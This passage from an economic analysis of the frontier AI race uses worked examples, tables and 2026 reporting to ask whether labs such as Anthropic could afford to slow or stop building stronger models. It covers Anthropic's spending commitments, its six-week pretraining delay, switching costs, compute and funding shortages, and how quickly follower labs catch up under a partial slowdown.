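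Now suppose the lab could hold its gross profit at $10 billion a year by spending $5 billion of it on research. After paying its staff, it would keep $3 billion a year, so in less than two and a half years it would make more than the $6.9 billion it could get by stopping. In this example the lab can afford to stop, but it would make more by continuing its research.

How much a lab should pay to avoid that price depends on how fast its income would fall. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and leave out staff costs. If income halves every h years after research stops, then:

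most worth spending on research each year = gross profit × d / (d + 0.10), where d = 0.693 / h

For a gross profit of $10 billion a year, this gives:

| Time for income to halve after stopping | Value today of stopping | Most worth spending each year to hold income steady |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $6.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 1 year | $12.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 3 years | $30.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
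| 10 years | $59.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Never | $100 billion | nothing |

A lab would spend nearly all its gross profit to keep its place if its models lost half their income in six months, but no more than two fifths if that took ten years. If keeping up costs more than the limit in the last column, the lab does better to stop.

### Three labs that left in 2024

Three well-funded American start-ups gave up building frontier models in 2024, and none of them went bankrupt.

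Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model it described as close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. The remaining company turned to building AI systems for businesses.

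Adept was developing agents that operate ordinary office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and about two thirds of its staff, and licensed its technology for a reported $330 million. Adept said that raising money would have taken up much of its attention if it had kept building its own large models.

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. In August 2024 Google rehired the company's two founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence. Character.AI said that many more ready-made models had become available, and that it would rely more on other firms' models alongside its own. In 2025 the app still had around 20 million monthly users.

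These firms stopped building models because the next one would cost more than they could raise. None of them earned much from selling models, so cheap rivals didn't drive them out by taking their customers. Cheap models even made it easier for Character.AI to stop, since it could buy models instead of building them.

We can't infer much from these cases about a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. The start-ups' most valuable asset was their researchers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google wanted to hire them. A large lab that stopped would be harder to rescue this way because it would have far more staff and debt. The departures also didn't slow the race much, since many of the researchers went on to build models for their new employers.

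### Trailing without stopping

Other companies have stayed in business without ever leading. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada sell models that governments, banks and other cautious customers can run on their own machines. Investors valued Cohere at about $6.8 billion in August 2025 and Mistral at €11.7 billion a month later. Both still train new models, but on budgets far smaller than a frontier lab's. A lab can therefore survive behind the frontier if it is small and offers something else, such as privacy or independence from American suppliers, but this is little help to a lab that has already grown large by leading.

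Anthropic may be a mild example of a lab falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks its models went through a rough patch compared with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% over the quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. When the figure came out, traders on prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by only about 4%, though they already knew of the rough patch.

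It isn't certain that quality was the cause. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, had cut some prices, and may have suffered from a summer lull. On Vercel, its share of spending rose in July and barely changed in August. Large companies also need more than one quarter to move their work elsewhere.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's spending commitments are the strongest evidence that a leading lab could not pay its debts if it stopped building stronger models. On November 2 the company disclosed that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo describes payments spread over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.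 Anthropic owes much of the money even if customers make little use of its models.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future work, roughly an eightieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

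Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. It also expects its growth rate to decline.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash and the gross profit from a run-off would together cover about a third of the commitments at best. In the third quarter its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. At a gross margin of 50%, that is $34 billion of gross profit a year, which would total about $49 billion if it halved every year after research stopped. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers' tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, which would mean a margin of about 85% and a run-off worth about $83 billion. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand in October, and its share sale in November raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety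 concerns*). Cash and run-off together come to between $260 billion and $295 billion.

Anthropic could try to rent out its reserved computing. At present, computing costs more on short-term rentals than under Anthropic's long contracts, so it might make a profit if those contracts allow it to sublet. But short-term prices would drop if demand for AI slumped or several labs stopped together, and a lab is most likely to stop in those conditions.

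A lab with financial commitments like Anthropic's would find it very hard to stop. But Anthropic chose to take these on because it expected to grow. Cheap rivals make the commitments riskier by threatening the income needed to pay for them. A lab that had planned for slower growth would owe less and could more easily afford to pause.

### What Anthropic told investors about keeping up

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic must use AI to speed up its own research or lose to its rivals. He calls this "closing the loop" and considers it the company's core business plan. If he were right, Anthropic would have to do much more than keep up with cheap models.

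The passages that other reporters quote support a weaker claim. In them, Anthropic says it increasingly uses AI to speed up its research, and describes this largely as a danger. In the amended filing, published five days after Mowshowitz's post, the company added that its next models may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted it had been slow to notice an earlier large speed-up, and that its models' abilities might improve faster than it can develop safeguards for them.

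Anthropic probably means something closer to a warning that it could fall behind if rivals used AI in research more effectively, which would be an ordinary risk for a prospectus to list. It can't be claiming that it will fail unless AI builds its own successors unaided, because it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. IT之家 notes that sceptics may see talk of self-improving models as salesmanship.

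Anthropic's position on slowing down alone has shifted slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but would not limit the pace of frontier development alone. Five weeks later, Anthropic took a small step on its own.

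### The six-week delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wants to improve security first, along with alignment, the work of making a model behave as its makers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and the company might extend it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other steps, which Anthropic calls experiments. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

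*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial." His reason, according to Parekh, was that American labs are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay, expects Anthropic's lead to amount to less than a month when it matters most. If so, a six-week delay would erase that lead.

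Estimates by Zhang and colleagues for OpenRouter's customers allow a rough guess at how much revenue a lab would lose by pausing. A leading lab that stands still while its rivals advance loses share at a rate of about 2.07 a year, so it would lose about 21% of its share in six weeks (1 − e^−(2.07 × 6/52)). Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If its revenue were 21% lower for six weeks, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or a tenth of a quarter's sales.

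This estimate is probably too high, because most of Anthropic's customers change models less readily than OpenRouter's, and Anthropic's research continues during the delay. It would be too low if Anthropic stayed six weeks behind its old schedule permanently. The pause on releases could cost more than the training delay, because it has no end date and holds back models that are closer to being sold.

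Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run also seems to do little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research.

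The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over more of the research. Lifland reports that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

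These forecasts come from a single model of how AI research speeds up, and they are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the pretraining delay does little harm to Anthropic for the same reason that it does little for safety.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher, at $106.45, on the day it announced a slowdown in AI development, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The company's market value rose by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion.

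Some of that gain had other causes. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day, Alphabet rose 7.4%, and bargain hunters may have been buying Anthropic because it had fallen below its offer price of $83 the week before. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which was a reminder of what its models can do. But a gain of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets demand the fastest possible progress. In September, Albergotti (2026) had suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Some investors may have welcomed the restraint, and others may have decided that six weeks hardly mattered.

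If Anthropic instead announced that it would build no more models, most of its market value would disappear. The run-off and the cash together come to at most $295 billion, about a fifth of that value, before subtracting its commitments. The other four fifths must come from growth and from models it has yet to build.

Shareholders could sell their shares, but they could not easily force Anthropic to change course. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors accepted these terms and paid more than the $70 to $78 a share estimated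 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Even so, a falling share price would hurt Anthropic, because it will need to raise more money for computing if its revenue disappoints, and because its staff hold shares. Its managers could slow down a good deal without losing their jobs, but they would risk the money that pays for the rest of the company's work.

### Reasons to race apart from cheap rivals

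Labs have other reasons to build stronger models. The largest is the hope of much higher earnings, which would remain even if nobody ever copied a model. A company that built AI able to do most office work could earn far more than anyone earns from models today, and Anthropic's commitments of $895 billion only make sense if it expects something of that kind.

Rivalry with China is another motive for building stronger models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic makes a similar argument about business in its prospectus, warning that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). This motive depends on who has the strongest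 AI, so it would remain even if old models earned money for decades. But it is a stronger reason to stay ahead of China than to build as fast as possible, and Amodei himself thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat.

A lab's mission can also give it a reason to keep building. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic's founders believed that a careful lab at the front could push other labs to be careful by winning over staff and customers. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the lab in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. On that view, the mission would justify staying near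 the front but not straining to be first.

CA23 adds another motive, influence over policy, since a commercially successful lab has more say in what governments do. This motive does depend on income, and cheap competition strengthens it.

A lab that slows down may lose some researchers and attract others. Researchers like to work on the strongest models, and the three start-ups of 2024 show how quickly a lab can lose its people. But many of the same people want a slower pace. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They cited "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Amodei says many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its responsible practices, but its reputation was under strain by November.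 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from AI safety advocates whom the company had once counted as its closest allies. Slowing down a little may help a lab in that position to hire.

### If old models stayed profitable

If customers stayed with the models they had and prices held, the lab in the example, which earns $10 billion a year, would not need to spend anything on research to protect that income. But if a stronger model would earn it another $10 billion a year by doing work that no existing model can do, the lab should be willing to spend up to that much each year to have it. Customer loyalty would reduce the reward for advancing, because it would be harder to win business from rivals, but whoever built the better model could still sell it for new kinds of work.

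Companies that don't depend on selling models already keep building new ones. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising and could pay for their existing models indefinitely, yet both spend heavily on new ones. For years Meta gave its best-known models away, so it can hardly have been trying to protect its income from them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, before it released ChatGPT and before it had cheap rivals.

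Anthropic likewise bought much more computing power after its profitable second quarter of 2026 instead of holding its spending steady. If its old models had been more profitable, it might have had more money to spend on the next one.

So the race would probably go on if old models kept their value, although labs would have less reason to hurry. A lab with a durable income could wait six weeks, or six months, without losing much revenue, and it could promise to wait with less fear of what a rival might do in the meantime. Removing the pressure from cheap models would make slowing down affordable, but labs would still need a reason to do it.

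## Market changes that could ease the pressure

A lab in the two-lab game would have a reason to hold if it earned more by holding while its rival advanced, or less by advancing alone. Labs can change both payoffs themselves, without a law or an agreement, by adjusting what they sell and on what terms. Most of these changes work by making customers slower to leave.

### Agents in place of raw access

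A customer who buys API access can replace the model by changing one setting, but a lab that sells a managed agent picks the model, stores the agent's records and connects the agent to the customer's tools. To use a rival's better model, the customer has to move the records and tool connections. The lab can also send routine steps to a cheap model and keep the savings, which would go to the customer if the customer did the routing.

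In *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, the developer Alderson expects leading labs to go further and sell their strongest models only inside such agents, with no API. Rivals would then find it harder to collect outputs to train on. A lab would earn more from keeping its current model, but also more from building a stronger one, because each new lead would last longer. The move would also be risky for a company like Anthropic, which by Alderson's account gets about 80% of its revenue from API use.

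Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best evidence that a product can hold customers. Customers had built it into their systems for releasing software and checking compliance. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook credited it with 54% of the coding market among large companies and $2.5 billion in yearly revenue. But that was less than a seventh of Anthropic's yearly revenue, even at the first quarter's rate. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats deep integration as something Anthropic has yet to achieve.

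Labs also don't own most of the products that people build on their models. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* argues that lasting value is moving to the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, runs its tools and checks its output. It praises start-ups whose harnesses work with any model. Madrona invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this view, but the example of coding tools such as Cursor supports it. According to Alderson, these tools used to resell the labs' models for almost no profit, and cheap models now let them offer most of the quality and keep a margin. Even if users are very loyal to a tool, its maker can switch the model it runs on.

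### Long contracts

Anthropic's discounts for multi-year commitments have so far secured little of its business. In June it had $10.8 billion of future work under contract, about two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That total combines customers' advance payments with amounts they can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

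Once a lab stops research, multi-year contracts help it much only if the discounts are small. The hypothetical lab's gross profit starts at $10 billion a year and halves every year after it ends research, so it earns $12.6 billion in the first three years. If customers who bring in half of that profit sign three-year contracts, the profit from them stays at $5 billion a year, and the three-year total rises to $21.3 billion. At a gross margin of 50%, those customers bring in $10 billion of revenue a year and cost $5 billion to serve. A 20% discount cuts the revenue to $8 billion but leaves the cost unchanged, so the profit from them drops to $3 billion a year. The three-year total is then $15.3 billion, and the contracts add $2.7 billion instead of $8.7 billion.

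Long contracts also expire. A lab that did not improve its model during a three-year contract would be offering a product three years out of date at renewal. Long contracts are therefore more useful to a lab that wants to delay its next model than to one that wants to stop building new ones.

Many customers don't want to commit to one supplier. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Madrona reports that Uber and Priceline have set limits on their token spending. Customers also have reason to want a second supplier because, according to Madrona, the June suspension of Fable 5 taught them that a supplier's model can disappear overnight.

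### What loyal customers do to the race

Switching costs change both numbers in the game, as this invented example shows. Two labs each get 100 jobs a month from their customers. An open-weight model already matches both labs' models. Each job costs $6 to serve, and hosts of the open-weight model charge the same amount. A new model would do work worth $3 more per job. The table gives each lab's monthly profit before the cost of building the new model.

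| Cost to a customer of switching, per job | Neither lab advances | Only one advances | Both advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 each | $600 for that lab, $0 for the other | $100 each |
| $4 | $400 each | $700 for that lab, $100 for the other | $400 each |

If it costs a customer $1 to switch labs, a lab that advances alone can charge its own customers $10 per job and earn $4. It can also win the rival's customers by charging just under $8, which earns it almost $2 per job. If switching costs the customer $4, the lab can charge its own customers $13, but it would have to sell below cost to win the rival's.

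Customer loyalty makes it less profitable for a lab to advance alone. Doing so adds $500 to its profit when switching costs customers $1, and only $300 when it costs them $4. But loyalty also makes customers more valuable to keep. If the rival advances, matching it adds $100 when switching costs $1 and $300 when it costs $4.

Whether switching costs slow the race depends on the cost of the new model. When switching is cheap, one lab will build the model whether it costs the equivalent of $200 or $400 a month. When switching is expensive, both labs will build it at $200 and neither will at $400. Managed agents, long contracts and deep integration make switching expensive, so they slow the race only when the next model costs a lot compared with what it adds. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, which helps, but nobody outside the labs knows how their cost compares with what they add.

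Coding agents may also reduce these switching costs. Much of the cost of leaving a supplier comes from rewriting the software that connects to it, which these agents do well.

### Models that learn a customer's work

An employee who has spent years at a company is hard to replace, even with someone cleverer. A model that learned from each customer's corrections, documents and past cases could become hard to replace in the same way. Today most models don't change as customers use them, although the software around a model can store notes for it to read. Alderson lists continual retraining among the breakthroughs that could come with the next generation of models.

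Models that learn on the job could ease the pressure in two ways. A lab would keep customers without improving its general model, and a stronger new model might lose to an old one that had learned the job. The lab's own new models would face the same problem unless it could carry the learning over to them, in which case only its rivals would still face it.

Whether a model that learns from a customer's work ties that customer to the lab depends on who holds the record of what the model learned. Madrona gives the example of a security company that has processed ten thousand real incidents. It advises such companies to own and organize their data, so that they can adapt whichever model is best each quarter and take the data along to the next. If customers follow that advice, learning ties them to their own records rather than to the lab. If the learning sits in weights that the lab keeps, they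 can't take it with them. There is no good sales evidence yet, because labs have hardly begun to sell such models. Labs would also have to test many slightly different models for safety instead of one.

### Specialists and smaller models

Shaked and Sutton's theory implies that labs selling different things don't have to match each other's prices. A lab could specialise in law, chemistry or government work and charge for being good at it. Madrona claims that models tuned for one field beat general frontier models on narrow, valuable tasks, but gives no figures. Madrona also reports a rumour that Mistral, whose selling points include independence from American suppliers, was raising money at a valuation of about $23 billion, well above its €11.7 billion valuation in September 2025.

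Specializing lets a lab earn more without building a stronger model, as long as general models can't do the same specialized work. A specialist can also start from someone else's open weights and avoid the cost of a frontier training run. This is an attractive option for a small lab, but one field may not bring in enough revenue for a lab with commitments as large as Anthropic's. PitchBook already worries about Anthropic's dependence on coding, where demand could level off or split among specialized tools.

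A lab can also earn money from small models that cost little to serve. If it serves them for less than its competitors do, it keeps the savings as profit even when customers see no difference in quality. Alderson notes that serving models at large scale is still hard and that a firm's private engineering improvements can give it an edge, but he expects the profit from selling tokens alone to head towards zero. When xAI released Grok 4.5, it charged $6 per million output tokens, about what hosts charged for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

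A lab that charges $6 per million output tokens has to sell far more tokens than one that charges flagship prices. Suppose a lab keeps a third of that $6, and half of the $50 that Fable 5.1 costs. It would have to sell 12.5 million cheap tokens to earn as much as it does from a million expensive ones. Cheap models also do little to reduce the reward for building stronger ones. Labs make many of them by distilling their own flagships, so a good business in small models is one more reason to build the next large one.

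### Advertising

Advertising income depends much more on how many people use a product, and how often, than on whether its model is the best, so it is the most durable income a lab could have. Alderson estimates that at least a billion people use ChatGPT each month, and cites Google's long dominance of search as evidence that consumers rarely change their habits. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving free users in 2025, so roughly $4.50 a year in advertising income per user would have covered that cost.

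OpenAI has begun to show ads but hasn't published its ad revenue. Not every lab has this option. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that Anthropic is not building an advertising network, and quotes an analyst at the research firm Emarketer who doesn't consider Claude competitive as a consumer product.

However, advertising does little to change whether a lab earns more by holding or advancing. If ads brought each lab in the two-lab game 2 more whatever it did, a lab whose rival advanced would earn 3 by holding and 5 by advancing, instead of 1 and 3. The ads would let it survive if it held, but it would still earn more by advancing.

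Meta earns most of its money from advertising, yet its spending on AI has grown so fast that the credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on the company from stable to negative in October 2026 (Ma, 2026, *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*). A lab that relies on advertising also has a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot for longer and to let advertisers influence the answers.

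### Fewer sellers

A single owner of both labs in the game would hold, because the two labs together earn 12 if neither advances, 9 if one does and 6 if both do. Mergers therefore lower the gain from advancing, because the merged firm would take customers from itself.

In the real market, a merger would leave other rivals, and only a very large merger would matter. Under the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's records, a lab that stopped improving would keep about 13% of its share after a year if it started with 27% of sales, and about 24% if it started with 50%. Doubling in size would help a lab less than a rival's decision to slow down.

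The mergers and exits so far haven't left fewer frontier labs. In the clearest recent example, xAI, a model maker, bought Cursor, a coding tool. Alderson thinks xAI wanted Cursor's records of which edits developers accept and where models get stuck, which are useful for training better models. The exits of 2024 moved researchers to firms with more computing power.

New firms also keep arriving. AI start-ups took almost two thirds of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, and some of it went to new companies (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). In December Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a company that aims to speed up science with AI, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Consolidation would also raise prices and give a few companies more power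 over a technology that many people already fear.

### What labs do with extra money

A lab that earns more can spend more on its next model, and Anthropic's spending suggests that it will. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing bill by $4.3 billion, so it spent about 80 cents of each extra dollar on computing. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing rose from 48% of revenue to 58%.

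Some of that computing served new customers. But Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, a little over a quarter of the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes reports for all computing. This suggests that most of the computing went to research, though the published breakdowns disagree, so it is only a rough guide. Mowshowitz notes that the company plans to pay no dividends, so it will keep or invest whatever it doesn't spend on serving customers.

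In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar it took in, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered the difference, so OpenAI's research budget depended on how much they would put up. A better margin would have mattered mostly by making investors more willing to fund it.

The objection is somewhat weaker when investors will pay for any promising model, because a lab can then build its next model whether or not its present ones are profitable, and extra profit adds little to research. If investors hold back, labs have to pay for research out of sales, and each extra dollar of profit is much more likely to go into a training run. Measures that raise margins would therefore speed up research most when investment is scarce.

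Shareholders might prefer profits. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* predicted that labs would raise prices around their share sales because public investors want growing margins. Instead, labs cut prices in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's adjusted margin fell in the quarter before its share sale. Anthropic's shareholders have little power to insist on profits, because its founders control the votes.

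### When computing runs short

A shortage of computing can slow work on stronger models even if no one chooses to slow it. When a lab has more customers than it can serve, every chip it uses for research costs it sales. At a gross margin of 50%, a dollar of computing brings in two dollars from customers, so each dollar of computing used for research costs the lab two dollars in revenue. The shortage also weakens price competition, because labs have less reason to cut prices to attract customers they can't serve. This further reduces the pressure to build stronger models.

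Anthropic was in roughly this position in the third quarter and responded by renting more computing power. The high price helped push the company into an operating loss, but there is no sign in its accounts that it cut research to save money.

Anthropic's supply of computing is less secure than the size of its contracts implies. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements with SpaceX that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A year at that rate would cost more than the $29.2 billion, excluding leased chips, that Anthropic has scheduled in long-term purchases for 2027. Either side can end the first agreement on 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the second from March. SpaceX also sells its own models, so a competitor could take away much of Anthropic's computing on 90 days' notice. A further $213.8 billion of arrangements depend on other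 companies' financing, buildings or permits, or carry termination rights. Almost all of that computing would arrive after September 2027.

A shortage doesn't always reduce cheap competition. Moonshot's lack of chips in July gave it one more reason to publish Kimi K3's weights.

### When money runs short

By the autumn of 2026, money had become as much of a worry as chips. In mid-October, Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders financing the boom. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which had secured $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought, cut its target by a third, as Jay (2026) recounts from The Wall Street Journal in *AI泡裂纳指崩了！OpenAI融资暴雷，A社被华尔街「垃圾」评级*. The Nasdaq lost 3.5% on October 30, and The Next Web reported a further fall of 5.5% on November 5. By then Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply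 crunch*, was asking whether the world had enough capital to pay for every company's plans.

Anthropic was affected too. Jay reports that Blackstone, one of its main backers, expected the company to get an investment-grade credit rating by the end of the year, but later warned other investors that the rating might be at the upper end of "junk". Many pension and insurance funds are not allowed to buy junk debt, and the remaining lenders charge more. A junk rating need not stop a large lab. If it added two percentage points to the cost of a $63 billion chip lease, Anthropic would pay about $1.3 billion more a year, or 2% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate.

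Suppliers can also use their own good credit to help a lab get financing. Under that lease, a new company funded by Blackstone and three large banks will own the Broadcom chips and rent them to Anthropic from 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb the losses if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom wants to sell chips, so it has a reason to keep supporting the spending after ordinary lenders have become nervous.

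Weaker firms had fewer ways around the problem. KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* describes an autumn calendar of technology share sales that shrank until only Anthropic's was left. Two days before that sale closed, *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026) reported that financing costs were rising. Anthropic still completed the IPO, the largest in history. It had little urgent need for the money, since at the end of June it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

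The autumn's shortage of money hurt the weaker firms first, but it also hurt at least one leader. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had already cut its plans for computing infrastructure from about $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, according to Madrona. Any effect on frontier models will come slowly, because labs order computing a year or more ahead. Anthropic's scheduled long-term purchases rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. A shortage that began in late 2026 would mostly limit what labs can train near the end of the decade.

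If a shortage of money does hit every lab, it would slow them together, with no agreement to negotiate or enforce. That is an advantage over a pause by a single company, because Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading lab loses share about four times as fast when it stops alone as when all the closed labs stop. Chinese labs with state backing would feel the shortage less, so cheap open-weight models would probably keep coming.

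A lab that can't borrow will also find it hard to hold off on building a stronger model, because it depends on this quarter's sales and a stronger model is the surest way to raise them. If the lab fails, its researchers and chips will go to labs that still have money, which could speed those labs up.

Investors' mood can also change quickly. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*, reported that the shares fell more than 6% before trading opened on November 20, the day after the sale closed. Ten days later, the day Anthropic announced its delay, the shares finished well above their offer price.

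## Policies that could ease the pressure without a worldwide slowdown

Several proposals from 2026 would have governments slow AI labs without waiting for China to join. A funding shortage might also slow every lab at once, but nobody can choose when one starts or ends. Other policy proposals would protect the income labs get from their existing models without limiting the pace of development. People often recommend both kinds together, although one can speed up the race while the other slows it.

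### Protecting profit or slowing everyone

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for some years, to encourage research by making the reward larger. Rules that stop rivals from copying an AI model work in much the same way, so they may speed up the race to build stronger models.

In the earlier example, a model earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and then its profit halves every three months. With a four-month lead, it can earn up to $8.3 billion. If a ban on copying extended that lead by three months, it could earn up to $11.3 billion, and the lab could justify spending 36% more to create it.

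The same ban does much less for a lab that stops building stronger models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading lab that stopped improving its models would keep about 21% of its share of sales after a year if all open-weight models stopped improving too, compared with 13% if they kept improving. Most of the customers it lost would go to other leading labs, which would overtake it through their own research.

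Another option is a rule that slows every leading lab equally. In the two-lab game, a law that stopped both labs from advancing would raise each one's profit from 3 to 6. A milder rule that only made advancing alone less profitable could do the same if each lab trusted the other not to advance, and outside inspectors could give them that confidence. Because either rule could raise the labs' profits, competition authorities have reason to look closely when labs ask for one.

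### When followers keep going

A slowdown that covers only some labs lets the others catch up, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead, so that followers would need eight months at full speed to get to where the leaders are today. The leaders then halve their speed. Every month the followers make a full month of normal progress and the leaders make half a month, so the gap shrinks by half a month and closes after 16 months. In general:

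months until followers catch up = lead / (followers' speed − leaders' speed)

Followers may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' outputs and methods. If they drop to three quarters of their normal speed, the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and takes 32 months to close.

| Lead at the start | Followers at full speed | Followers at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
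| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, so a lab that halved its speed while the others kept going could lose its lead in about half a year. The longer rows in the table cover the lead over Chinese models, which Epoch AI and CAISI estimate at about four to eight months. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

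The time until followers catch up overstates how much a slowdown delays progress, because the leaders keep moving at half speed. In the 16-month case they make eight months of normal progress, so the frontier is delayed by eight months, the same as their original lead. Stopping completely would cause the same delay, but followers would catch up in half the time. If followers slow to three quarters of normal speed while the leaders move at half speed, the delay doubles to 16 months. More generally, if followers slow by half as much as the leaders do, the delay is twice the lead, however much the leaders slow.

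Whether an eight-month lead gives labs enough time depends on the goal. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. An eight-month lead would yield eight to 16 months, around the low end of that range. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short without an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate a deal with China, and would resume only if the talks failed.

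The commercial pressure also returns before the gap closes. After eight months at half speed, an eight-month lead has shrunk to four months, and cheap models can do more of the work that customers had been paying a premium for. A lab might then ask to leave the arrangement.

The table sets out what each of the main proposals would do.

| Policy | Whom it binds | Main effect on the race | Without China's agreement |
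|---|---|---|---|
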